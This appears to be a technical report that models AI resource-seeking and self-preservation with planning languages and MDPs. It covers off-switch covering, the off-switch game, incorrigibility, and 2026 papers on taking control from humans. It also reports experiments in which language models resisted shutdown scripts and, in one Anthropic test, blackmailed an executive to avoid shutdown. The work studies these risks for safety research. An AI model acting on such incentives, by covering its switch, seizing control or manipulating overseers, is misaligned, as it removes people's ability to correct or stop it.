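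Carbonell's program POLITICS, which used these rules to answer questions about international events, also shows how much depends on the goals an author supplies. Reasoning as a conservative American policymaker, it concluded that the United States should reject the Panama Canal treaty because Russia would try to take control of the canal. Its explanation was that Russia wanted to control the world. Carbonell had built this goal into the conservative ideology, along with a strong national defense as an instrumental goal of the United States. The program applied the same rules of reasoning to the liberal ideology, in which both countries' main goal was world peace.

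The rules were better suited to explaining actions than to predicting them. Carbonell observed that few people foresaw the Arab oil embargo of 1973, but almost everyone understood the reasons once it had begun. A program would have had to generate and test a vast number of possible moves to predict the embargo, but to explain it, the program only has to match it to the rule about threatening a more important goal and check that the rule's conditions hold. An overseer with a library of such rules could recognise many familiar strategies in a trace, but the library would not help with a strategy that nobody had written down.

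Pozanco and colleagues, who cite Carbonell's later work, show that a planner can now derive much of this. Carbonell illustrates blocking with a prison guard who guesses that a prisoner might steal the key and applies a rule about denying preconditions. Pozanco and colleagues' method needs no such rule, because it computes which facts the opponent must achieve to reach its goal and then uses an ordinary planner to find actions that remove one of them. But it does need a model of the opponent's possible actions and a list of candidate goals that includes the opponent's actual goal.

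## Acquiring resources

In every plan so far, the robot fetches money because it can't buy anything without it, and it stops when it has enough for its errand. People who worry about AI systems acquiring resources are usually worried about an agent that keeps collecting them when its present task needs nothing further. A planning language can express both kinds of behavior, but an ordinary planner derives only the first unless someone changes the problem.

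### Counting money

The fluent `has-money` is either true or false, so it can record that the robot needs money but not how much. For a few banknotes, an author could write `has-note-1`, `has-note-2` and so on. The numeric quantities of PDDL 2.1 are more convenient:

```
(:action take-banknote
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-office) (cupboard-open)
                     (>= (notes-in-cupboard) 1))
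  :effect (and (decrease (notes-in-cupboard) 1)
               (increase (notes-held) 1)))
```

If coffee costs two banknotes, buying it has the precondition `(>= (notes-held) 2)`, and the planner works out that the robot must take a banknote twice.

However, quantities without an upper limit create infinitely many states, which can make planning undecidable. Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023), in *Planning over Integers*, proved that two numeric variables and one variable with finitely many values are enough to make it undecidable, even if actions only add constants to the numbers and conditions only compare a number with a constant. To prove this, they wrote rules such as "halve an even number; triple an odd number and add one" as planning problems in which the goal is to reach 1. The mathematician John Conway had shown that for some rules of this type, no algorithm can tell for every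 starting number whether repeating the rule ever leads to 1. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, showed that if the two numeric variables are the only variables, a program can always determine whether a plan exists.

A modeller can avoid the problem by limiting every quantity. If the cupboard starts with ten banknotes and no action creates more, the model has only finitely many states. But the kind of agent people worry about can earn or make more of a resource indefinitely, so it has no such limit.

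### Why a shortest plan contains no surplus

Suppose the cupboard contains ten banknotes and coffee costs one. The robot could take two and still deliver the coffee. But if we delete the step of taking the second banknote, every later step still works, so the plan that takes two is not the shortest.

This argument relies on three features of classical planning. The goal is all-or-nothing, so the robot gains nothing from being able to buy a second coffee. Each extra action makes the plan longer. The plan ends once the goal is reached, so leftover money has no use.

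A planner that accepts any valid plan might still return one with a surplus, but only by accident. A surplus also doesn't always make the plan longer. If the domain file has one action for taking a banknote and another for taking a cash box containing 200 euros, the two plans have the same length and the planner may return either. A reader who sees the robot carry 200 euros to buy a three-euro coffee therefore can't conclude that anything in the planning problem favored the larger amount.

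### When a surplus pays

Suppose we replace the all-or-nothing goal with a utility function that counts delivered coffees. Each coffee costs one banknote, and the robot can carry any number of banknotes and coffees. Delivering n coffees takes 4 + 3n steps in one trip and 2 + 5n steps in separate trips, so ten coffees take 34 steps or 52. A planner that maximises the number of coffees and breaks ties in favour of shorter plans will have the robot take all ten banknotes before its first trip.

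These ten banknotes may not be a surplus, since the robot has a use for every one of them. With a utility function that has no upper limit, the robot never has enough money. If it could also earn money and had no deadline, there would be no best plan, because a longer plan could always deliver more coffee.

Uncertainty about later tasks can produce a surplus in the stricter sense. Suppose the robot's present task is only to get a coffee, which it completes at the café. With probability p, its next task will be to get a sandwich there, and otherwise it will need no more money. Picking up a second banknote takes one step while the robot is at the open cupboard. Once the robot is at the café, it takes three steps, because the robot has to return to the office, pick up the banknote and go back.

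| Banknotes taken at first | Steps for the coffee | Steps for the sandwich, if requested | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 4 | 5 + 4p |
| Two | 6 | 1 | 6 + p |

The two totals are equal when p, the chance of a sandwich request, is 1/3, so a planner that minimises expected steps takes the second banknote when p is above 1/3. Taking it reduces the expected total from 7 steps to 6.5 if p is 1/2, but raises it from 5.8 to 6.2 if p is 1/5.

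The same arithmetic applies to a single task whose cost is uncertain, for instance if the coffee might cost two banknotes and the robot learns the price only at the café. In general, the threshold is the cost of acquiring something now divided by the cost of acquiring it later. This threshold also limits how much the robot accumulates. In this example, the robot should not take a banknote that it has less than a one-in-three chance of needing, however many the cupboard contains.

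### Preparing for tasks nobody has assigned

Robotics researchers use essentially this calculation. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives PDDL tasks one at a time. Among the states s that complete the current task, their method looks for the one that minimises

V(s₀ → s) + Σ P(τ′) V(s → τ′)

The first term is the cost of getting from the current state s₀ to s. The second is the expected cost of one further task τ′, weighted by the probability P(τ′) that somebody will assign it. In their example, the quickest way to clear a table is to move a plate to the desk, but putting it in the sink makes it easier to wash later. Computing the second term exactly is often too slow, so they trained a neural network to estimate it. In simulated worlds of movable blocks, the method reduced total cost by 5%.

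The method leads to less hoarding than the formula might suggest. The formula accounts only for the next task, so it never favors gathering more than that task might require. To save time, the search also evaluates alternative positions only for objects that the lowest-cost plan already moves. In the office, that plan doesn't move the second banknote, so the search would not evaluate taking it even at p = 0.9.

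Dhakal and colleagues also let the robot prepare before it has any task, which reduced costs by 11%. In this case they drop the first term and minimise only the expected cost of the future task. Preparatory steps then add nothing to the total, so any chance of needing the second banknote justifies taking it, whereas before the chance had to exceed one third.

In *Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning*, Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2019) also ignore the cost of reaching a prepared state, though they say that including it would be straightforward. Besides centroids, they define the minimum covering state, which minimizes the highest cost of reaching any of the goals. For the errands involving coffee, a sandwich or stamps, this means being in the office with money in hand. No errand takes more than four steps from there, whereas stamps take five from the centroid, which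 is being in the café with money in hand. Both ways of preparing for an unknown errand therefore begin with getting the money.

They do so only because the money covers one purchase. Pozanco and colleagues point out that when all the possible goals can be true together, a state in which they are all true is both a centroid and a minimum covering state. If the cupboard contained three banknotes, the best-prepared robot would have spent them all and delivered the coffee, the sandwich and the stamps before anyone asked.

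Anticipation can also favor waiting. In *Anticipatory On-Line Planning*, Burns, Benton and colleagues sampled possible sequences of future requests and chose the action with the lowest average cost across them. They simulated drones that photograph strips of land, and in well over three-quarters of runs the method beat a planner that considered only the requests already received. It could move idle drones toward places where requests were likely. In a simulated factory, by contrast, it could save money by leaving a damaged part alone until more parts needed repair, since one repair fixed them all.

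### A model of resource-seeking agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to prove Omohundro's claim about resources in a simple mathematical model. They divide the universe into n regions, each of which is in some state sᵢ. At every time step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses one action aᵢ in each. The resources Rᵢ that it allocates to a region determine which actions are available there. An action changes the region's state and may also consume or produce resources. The agent's stock at the next step consists of everything it left unallocated plus whatever comes back from the regions:

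Rₜ₊₁ = (Rₜ − all Rᵢ) ∪ (resources returned by each region)

Resources can be energy or matter, but also machines and techniques. The agent's utility is a sum over regions,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and it depends only on the final state. Resources don't appear in it, so the agent has no reason to acquire them except to use them. The proofs rely on four definitions:

- The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region.
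- A *null action* produces no new resources.
- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region, each of which returns all the resources it uses and at least one of which produces something new.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

The key and the cupboard are an example of a "cheap lunch", because the robot needs the key to get the money but still has the key afterwards. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. However, their formal definition excludes solar panels, because it requires every action to return what it used, and building a panel does not.

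They first prove a lemma about an agent that is indifferent to region i. Suppose a strategy performs only null actions there, and the region has a cheap lunch that needs only resources the strategy leaves idle. Adding the lunch never lowers the agent's utility, because the agent has at least as many resources at each step as before and can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. Only region i ends up different, and its state doesn't matter to the agent. So some optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

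Another optimal strategy may still leave region i alone. The main theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get in the other regions without additional resources. If a cheap lunch in region i supplies resources that let the agent get more than u in the other regions, then *every* optimal strategy includes an action in region i that produces new resources. A further theorem extends this to an agent that cares about region i, provided the gain in the other regions exceeds the difference in utility between region i's best and worst states.

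These results differ from those for the coffee robot because the model leaves out the cost of acting. The agent acts in all regions at once, and nothing penalises a longer strategy. If each action that produced resources had even a tiny cost, the lemma would fail, and the main theorem would hold only when the gain exceeded the cost.

The theorems are also weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources". The main theorem guarantees one resource-producing action in the region. Whether the agent takes everything depends on how much it can do with more resources.

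### The Bit Universe

In the paper's worked example, more resources are almost always useful. Each region is a string of m symbols, where 0 and 1 stand for two orderly arrangements of matter and X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and releases one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end, where each 1 in region i has weight wᵢ ≥ 0.

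Suppose people live in region h, which is 0110, and the only other region is 0000. The agent gives the other region a weight of 1 and region h a weight of 0. If it leaves region h alone, it has to burn two of the other region's bits to change the remaining two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four bits of region h, it can change the other region to 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that whenever the other regions begin with at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in region h.

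An agent that cares about region h may still change it. If the weight of region h is 2, the agent burns bits elsewhere to change region h to 1111. For any positive weight, at most one 0 remains there, so people who liked their region as 0110 lose that pattern.

PDDL 2.1 can express this example. Burning and changing bits are ordinary actions, energy is a numeric quantity, and a plan metric can maximise the weighted count of 1s. Actions in a PDDL plan normally happen one at a time, but this makes no difference when the metric ignores plan length. An optimal planner would then derive a plan that burns region h from the physics and the metric alone. Causal links in the resulting trace would lead from each burned bit in region h to a changed bit elsewhere, so a checker could identify what the energy was for.

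### Trade and the regions where people live

Hall and Waser had argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for most goals. In the model, an agent can get resources out of a region by trading with the people there or by using force. If trade yields a net three units of energy and force a net five, an agent indifferent to the region uses force, provided it can use the extra energy. If resistance reduces the yield of force to two, it trades. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent cooperates only while cooperation yields more than force. They think it is reasonable to assume that it does only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

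They also reply to the suggestion that space contains so many resources that a powerful AI would leave humanity alone. They argue that even if more energy is available elsewhere, the AI would leave Earth's resources alone only if they weren't worth the effort of taking as well. That seems implausible, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. This reply is strongest in a model where the agent acts everywhere at once. A planner that performs one action at a time and discounts later rewards could go to the richest region first and delay using Earth's resources, perhaps for a long time.

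The paper acknowledges other simplifications. Its agent knows the result of every action and always finds the best strategy. The authors expect that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates these abilities would also strip a region of resources if it could figure out how, but they say the model cannot show when a particular limited system would start to do so. The model also gives regions sharp boundaries, which real regions lack, and represents other people and agents only through how a region responds to actions. The agent itself is outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

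### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the model offers little support for fears of an AI catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals; that many intelligent agents would pursue those things; and that they would pursue them so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

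Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent indifferent to humanity would treat it badly, and compares this to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise write that their model isn't meant to be surprising. Thorstad's more important point is that most decision-makers sometimes move resources from one place to another, but a catastrophe requires them to take a great deal. The main theorem doesn't show that they would, because it guarantees only a single resource-producing action. In the Bit Universe the agent does take that much, but only because each additional 1 is worth as much as the last.

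Thorstad also objects that human designers choose the weight of region h, the human region, and could make it large so that resources would flow there. His argument is less convincing here, partly because he describes the Bit Universe differently from the original. In his version, 0 stands for a spent bit and only 1s can supply energy, so changing a 0 to a 1 looks like a repair. In the original, 0 and 1 are both orderly arrangements, and people may prefer 0110 to 1111. A large weight makes the agent pursue its own idea of a good region more thoroughly. To protect 0110, the designers would have to assign utility to that arrangement itself. In the example above, stripping region h gains the agent two 1s elsewhere, so a utility of more than 2 for leaving it at 0110 would be enough. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether designers can specify what people value, which the theorems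 don't settle.

He suspects that the model's agent is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. But the theorems assume nothing about what the agent understands. An agent could predict human objections perfectly and still give them no weight. Whether real AI systems will be like this is an empirical question. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up research, and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models recognise such objections, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act when pursuing a goal.

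Thorstad also suggests several ways to make an agent resist harmful trade-offs, some of which work better in the model than others:

- **Priority for worse-off regions.** Such a utility function can still be a sum over regions, so the theorems continue to apply.
- **Moral constraints on actions.** The model's utility depends only on the final state, so it cannot represent an objection to theft as such unless the state records that a theft took place.
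- **Discounting objectionable acts.** Thorstad proposes multiplying an act's utility by the probability that people would judge it non-catastrophic, or by the square of that probability. If utility has no ceiling, a large enough gain can outweigh this. An act worth 1,000 with a probability of 0.1 still scores 10 after squaring, more than an unobjectionable act worth 5. His alternative of ignoring every act below some probability avoids this problem, as long as the estimates are accurate.
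- **Bounded utility.** Suppose the agent in the Bit Universe gains nothing from more than two 1s. It can reach two without touching region h, so the main theorem no longer applies. Burning region h is still just as good, however, because the lemma holds.

A bound removes the incentive only if the agent is certain to reach the bound. If an attempt to change a bit might fail, spare energy would raise the agent's chance of ending with two 1s, so it would again have a reason to burn region h.

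## Self-preservation

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a remark by its coauthor, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The coffee robot cannot be dead, because none of its ten fluents represents whether it is running. To include Russell's point, we can add an eleventh fluent, `robot-on`, that starts true and is a precondition of all seven actions.

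Regression then puts `robot-on` in every row after the goal, because the robot must be on to perform the next action. The same holds for the sandwich, the stamps and any other goal that takes at least one action. `robot-on` is therefore a landmark for all of them and scores 3/3, the same as having money, though it is a trivial landmark because it is true from the start.

Yet no plan protects `robot-on` from outside interference. Suppose the robot can also cover its off switch. The shortest plan for getting coffee leaves this step out because no other action requires the switch to be covered. Causal links protect `robot-on` only from the robot's own actions, and classical planning has no exogenous events that could switch the robot off.

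*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three ways to counter self-preservation. One, which it calls ignorance, is to build an agent that acts as if shutdown were certain not to happen. A classical planner acts this way by default.

### Events that switch the robot off

One way to add the danger is nondeterministic planning, in which an action can have several possible outcomes without probabilities. Each of the robot's actions could have a second outcome in which somebody has switched the robot off. A strong plan reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) points out that no plan can guarantee the goal if every relevant action might lead to an unrecoverable dead end. But if covering the switch is safe and removes the second outcome from all later actions, strong plans exist and every one begins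 by covering it. Because the outcomes have no probabilities, the planner takes this precaution however small the risk of being switched off.

A modeller could instead declare "robot off" a fail state. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) studies policies that must avoid such states. The robot would then protect its switch because the problem file required it to stay on. This would express self-preservation, but the planner would not have derived it from the robot's other goals.

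PDDL offers two ways to write a shutdown that happens at a known time. In PDDL 2.2, the problem file can state that `robot-on` becomes false after 60 minutes, and the robot can only hurry. PDDL+, which Fox and Long (2011), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, describe, adds events that the world triggers when their preconditions hold:

```
(:event power-down
  :parameters ()
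  :precondition (and (robot-on) (not (switch-covered))
                     (>= (minutes) 60))
  :effect (not (robot-on)))
```

If the errand takes 70 minutes, every valid plan covers the switch during the first hour, but if it takes 50, the shortest plan does not touch the switch. The planner derives the precaution, since the file specifies only the event's effect and what blocks it.

A reader of the plan may still miss why the agent covers the switch. Fox and Long specify that PDDL+ plans list the agent's actions and their times but not events, so the 70-minute plan includes the step of covering the switch but no shutdown. To find out what the step is for, a checker has to remove it and replay the plan against the domain file.

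*Planning with External Events* (Blythe, 2013) describes a planner that derives protective steps when events are uncertain. In one example, the planner must send a package from a post office in Pittsburgh to one in Seattle by taxi and plane. An unprotected package at an airport has a 10% chance of getting lost each hour. The planner first makes a plan that ignores events, then works out which events could ruin it. It can repair the plan by adding a branch that recovers afterwards, by reducing the time at risk, or by adding steps that make an event's preconditions false. No action recovers a lost package, so the planner rents an airport locker and keeps the package there until the taxi arrives.

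If we replace the package with the robot and the loss with a shutdown, the same procedure adds a step to cover the switch. A recovery branch doesn't help here either, because a robot that is off cannot carry it out. Blythe's planner stops making repairs once the plan's probability of success reaches a chosen threshold. With a 2% risk of shutdown at each of ten steps, the robot finishes with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so the planner adds the step if the threshold is 0.9 but not if it is 0.8.

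### When preventing shutdown pays

To decide whether the precaution is worth the delay, we need an MDP with a shutdown state that the robot never leaves, because a threshold does not compare the two. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, note that a widely used class of goal-oriented MDPs assumes that the goal is reachable from every state, which excludes catastrophes such as a plane crash. The assumption also excludes permanent shutdown. If the robot might never finish, the expected number of steps to the goal is infinite, so a planner cannot compare risky plans by that number. Discounted rewards avoid the problem, because being off forever is worth 0.

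Suppose a task takes n steps and is worth 1 when complete, and nothing else has any value. At each step, somebody switches the robot off with probability p. The robot can first spend one step covering the switch, which removes the risk from all later steps. The discount factor is g. (The reward here arrives after the last step. The earlier coffee calculation counted it during the last step, which would divide both values below by g and leave their order the same.)

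A robot that leaves the switch alone must survive n steps, so its expected value is

V(leave) = gⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that covers the switch needs n + 1 steps, but only the first is risky:

V(cover) = gⁿ⁺¹(1 − p)

Dividing both by gⁿ(1 − p) shows that covering the switch pays exactly when

g > (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is the fraction of the reward's value that remains after one extra step of delay. The right side is the probability of surviving the n − 1 risky steps that the cover saves. For p = 0.02 and g = 0.95, the values are:

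| Steps in task | (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ | Leave the switch | Cover the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| 7 | 0.886 | 0.606 | 0.650 |
| 10 | 0.834 | 0.489 | 0.557 |

The robot therefore covers the switch for a ten-step task and for the seven-step coffee errand, but not for a three-step task. Without discounting, a two-step task would be long enough to make covering the switch worthwhile. If covering the switch is worthwhile, the robot should do it first, because any delay adds another risky step.

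The reward contains nothing about survival, so preventing shutdown is a derived subgoal in the same sense as fetching the money. But it depends on several modelling choices. The robot must have an action that prevents the shutdown without too much delay or penalty. If covering the switch took three steps, it would be worse than leaving the switch uncovered for a ten-step task (0.483 against 0.489). An immediate penalty of 0.07 for covering the switch would also make it the worse choice. The model also treats being off as a single state in which nothing of value happens. If a colleague would finish the errand on time whenever the robot was off, the robot would have no reason to prevent shutdown.

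The probability p also does not depend on whether delivering the coffee is a good idea, so the person at the switch is modelled in the same way as a power cut.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues change this assumption. In their game, the robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct and chooses rationally.

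| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Deferring is best because the human stops the robot only when stopping it is an improvement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human tossed a coin, deferring would be worth only 0.1 and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

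Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 − e, so the robot should defer as long as e is below 0.4, the robot's own probability of doing harm by acting. A robot 95% sure that its action was good would defer only to a human who erred less than 5% of the time, and a certain robot would defer only to one who never erred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also find that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful.

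A planning language can express the game only if it can represent what the robot does not know. An agent in an ordinary MDP can replace uncertainty about its reward with the average reward, here 0.2, and behave in exactly the same way. This no longer holds when the agent can learn more about the reward. The modeller therefore has to include an unobserved fact, such as whether the human wants the coffee, and make the human's use of the switch depend on it.

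*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that this solution relies on the robot having a correct model. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a robot learns what a human values.) In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so its model values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so nothing the human says can change the robot's choice. The robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which makes its overall expected value negative whatever the human does.

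Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. Carey shows that hard-coding obedience does help, because the human can then recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which nobody can give the command, the expected value is negative again. Another fix is to give the robot a reward for shutting down that equals what it expects from continuing when it reaches the switch. This fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

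Carey's numbers are illustrative, but the objection doesn't depend on them. Uncertainty makes a robot defer only if its model includes the possibility that it is wrong in the relevant way. *Human Control* (2023) likewise shows that an agent that learns human values will obey shutdown requests under certain conditions, such as when it knows those values from its observations, but can often fail to obey when those conditions aren't met.

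### Preserving a goal

Omohundro also expected agents to protect their goals from modification. This is harder to encode than avoiding shutdown because the goal in STRIPS is not part of the state, so no action or event can alter it and no plan can contain a step that protects it. To change the goal, a user gives the planner a new problem file, and the old goal has no influence on the new plan.

To represent a threat to the goal, the author has to write the goal a second time, as a fact. Suppose `told-coffee` is true at the start and is a precondition of every step in the coffee errand, and an event can replace it with `told-tea`. The planner still evaluates plans by `coffee-delivered`. Reprogramming therefore prevents the delivery, as shutdown did, and the same calculation applies. If p is the chance of reprogramming at each step, spending one step to lock the robot's instructions is worthwhile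 when g exceeds (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This result depends on judging the robot's future by its original goal. If the reward instead follows the current instruction, a robot told to make tea earns 1 for making tea. Coffee takes seven steps and tea takes two. With g = 0.95, carrying on with the coffee is worth about 0.70, while spending one step to get somebody to change the instruction and then making tea is worth about 0.86, so the robot has a reason to seek reprogramming. Both versions are coherent MDPs that differ only in the rule that assigns the reward, and Omohundro's argument assumes the version that uses the original goal.

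The blog post *Toy model* describes a small world of agents that push boxes. One overseer has a remote control that turns agents off, and another has one that replaces an agent's utility function. An agent can take a remote by running over the overseer who holds it. If a remote can affect only one agent, and that agent takes it but never uses it, the post treats this as a clear example of self-protection or of protecting a utility function, depending on the remote. A checker could recognise the same pattern in a plan, because taking the remote supplies nothing that a later step needs and only removes a precondition of a harmful event. The post describes its simplest cases as "only mildly supportive" of convergence because so much depends on the situation.

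### Claims about shutdown and human override in 2026

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. Humans shut it down with probability p per step unless it takes control, which always succeeds but subtracts C from its reward once. With a discount factor of g, remaining under human control is worth 1/(1 − g(1 − p)), and taking control is worth g/(1 − g) − C. If p is 0.01 and C is 0, taking control is worth more when g is above about 0.91. If p is 0.01 and g is 0.99, it is worth more when C is below about 49.

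These formulas are correct for the model, and they resemble the calculation for the coffee robot. The main difference is that the task never ends, so it can't be too short to be worth protecting, as the three-step errand was. The broader claims are weaker. Saklakov states that an agent will have an incentive to take control for almost all reward functions, but by the paper's own figures, an agent with g = 0.5 and p = 0.5 loses by taking control even at no cost. The theorems by Turner and colleagues that Saklakov cites cover most reward functions under certain symmetries, not almost all. In the model, an aligned agent never takes control by definition, because alignment is represented as an enormous C.

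In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that humans can override should expect to achieve less of nearly any goal it regards as settled. In the ten-step task, for example, the risk of shutdown reduces the robot's expected value from 0.599 to 0.489. Clark acknowledges that the claim is "nearly analytic" once its conditions are explicit. The most important condition is that the agent does not expect being overridden to inform it about its goal or catch its mistakes. The robot in the off-switch game does not meet this condition, so that game's result is compatible with Clark's. Clark also distinguishes an incentive, where some available action would reduce the risk and be worth taking, from a regret, where there is no such action. For the coffee robot, an uncovered switch can be an incentive, while a power cut at a fixed time is a regret.

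Clark also argues, more ambitiously, that even a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare may not protect human control. Eliminating humanity would defeat that goal, but manipulating the few people who can override the agent would barely reduce total welfare. Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers in a population of 8.1 billion, so even if manipulation destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only about 0.00025%. By comparison, deterring the robot in the ten-step task takes a penalty of about 7% of the task's value. The argument depends on welfare adding up across people and on manipulation harming only the overseers. Clark accepts that it fails under theories of welfare in which everyone loses something when their overseers lose control.

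*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button. The coffee model makes the same assumption, since a delivered coffee is worth the same whether or not the robot covered its switch.

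Thorstad replies that people can ask an agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences will also distinguish between obeying and disobeying. The modeller can easily encode both points by adding a fact for the request, making the probability of disaster depend on it, and assigning a cost to covering the switch after a request. The first point is essentially the argument of the off-switch game, so Carey's objection applies to it. The second assumes that the agent cares about human preferences. Thorstad's stronger point is that anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe must argue that the agent would not care about them.

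Thorstad reports an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the problem was unclear instructions. This fits most of the results, but unclear instructions alone do not easily explain Grok 4's 72%.

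*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) contains no formal model, but it explains self-preservation much as this report does, as behavior that depends on the goal, the environment and the available actions. Chin describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a model working in a fictional company's email system learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several of the models tested threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. In planning terms, the shutdown was an event with the executive's intention as a precondition, and blackmail was one of the few actions that could make this precondition false.

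## Power as the ability to reach many goals

A robot with money is closer to finishing any errand than a robot without it, and a robot that is switched off can't finish any. Fetching money and guarding the off switch therefore both help a robot stay able to reach its goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a measure called POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. The measure needs only the states and transitions of an MDP, whereas the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares requires the modeller to decide beforehand what counts as a resource.

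### What POWER averages

Suppose an agent follows some policy from state s. Its *state visit distribution* gives a weighted count of its visits to each state, where a visit at step t counts as gᵗ and g is the discount factor. At g = 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever has a count of 1/(1 − g) = 10 for that state and 0 for every other. An agent that alternates between two states has a count of about 5.3 for the state it starts in and 4.7 for the other. If the transitions involve chance, the counts are expected values.

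The value of a policy under a particular reward function is each state's count multiplied by its reward, added up over all states. The set of visit distributions that an agent can produce from a state therefore describes its options there, whatever it wants. POWER measures how much an agent could typically get out of those options:

POWER(s, g) = ((1 − g)/g) × E[V\*(s, g) − R(s)]

- R is a reward function, drawn at random from a distribution that the analyst chooses, and R(s) is the reward it gives to state s.
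- V\*(s, g) is the highest discounted total that any policy can get from s under R.
- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, since it has no control over where it starts.
- E is the average over all the reward functions in the distribution.
- The factor (1 − g)/g turns a total into an average per step. The weights of the future steps, g + g² + g³ + …, add up to g/(1 − g), and without this factor the result would usually grow without limit as g approached 1.

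POWER is thus the average reward per future step for an agent that pursues its goal perfectly, averaged again over many possible goals.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with an environment of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down, and it can never go back. Each room has an entrance, a lower state and an upper state. In the right room, the agent can stay in the lower or the upper state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state but must return there after each visit to the upper one. Once the agent shuts down, it stays shut down.

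Every state has a random reward, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. A single reward averages 1/2, and the higher of two rewards averages 2/3.

After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward at every step, so POWER is 1/2. From the lower state of the right room, it can spend every future step in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, so POWER is 2/3.

The left room takes slightly more work. If the upper state has the higher reward, the best policy from the lower state is to alternate, and otherwise it is to stay put. In both cases, the agent gets the higher of the two rewards at odd steps and the lower state's reward at even steps. These average 2/3 and 1/2, so the expected discounted total is

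g(2/3) + g²(1/2) + g³(2/3) + … = g(2/3 + g/2)/(1 − g²)

Multiplying by (1 − g)/g gives (2/3 + g/2)/(1 + g).

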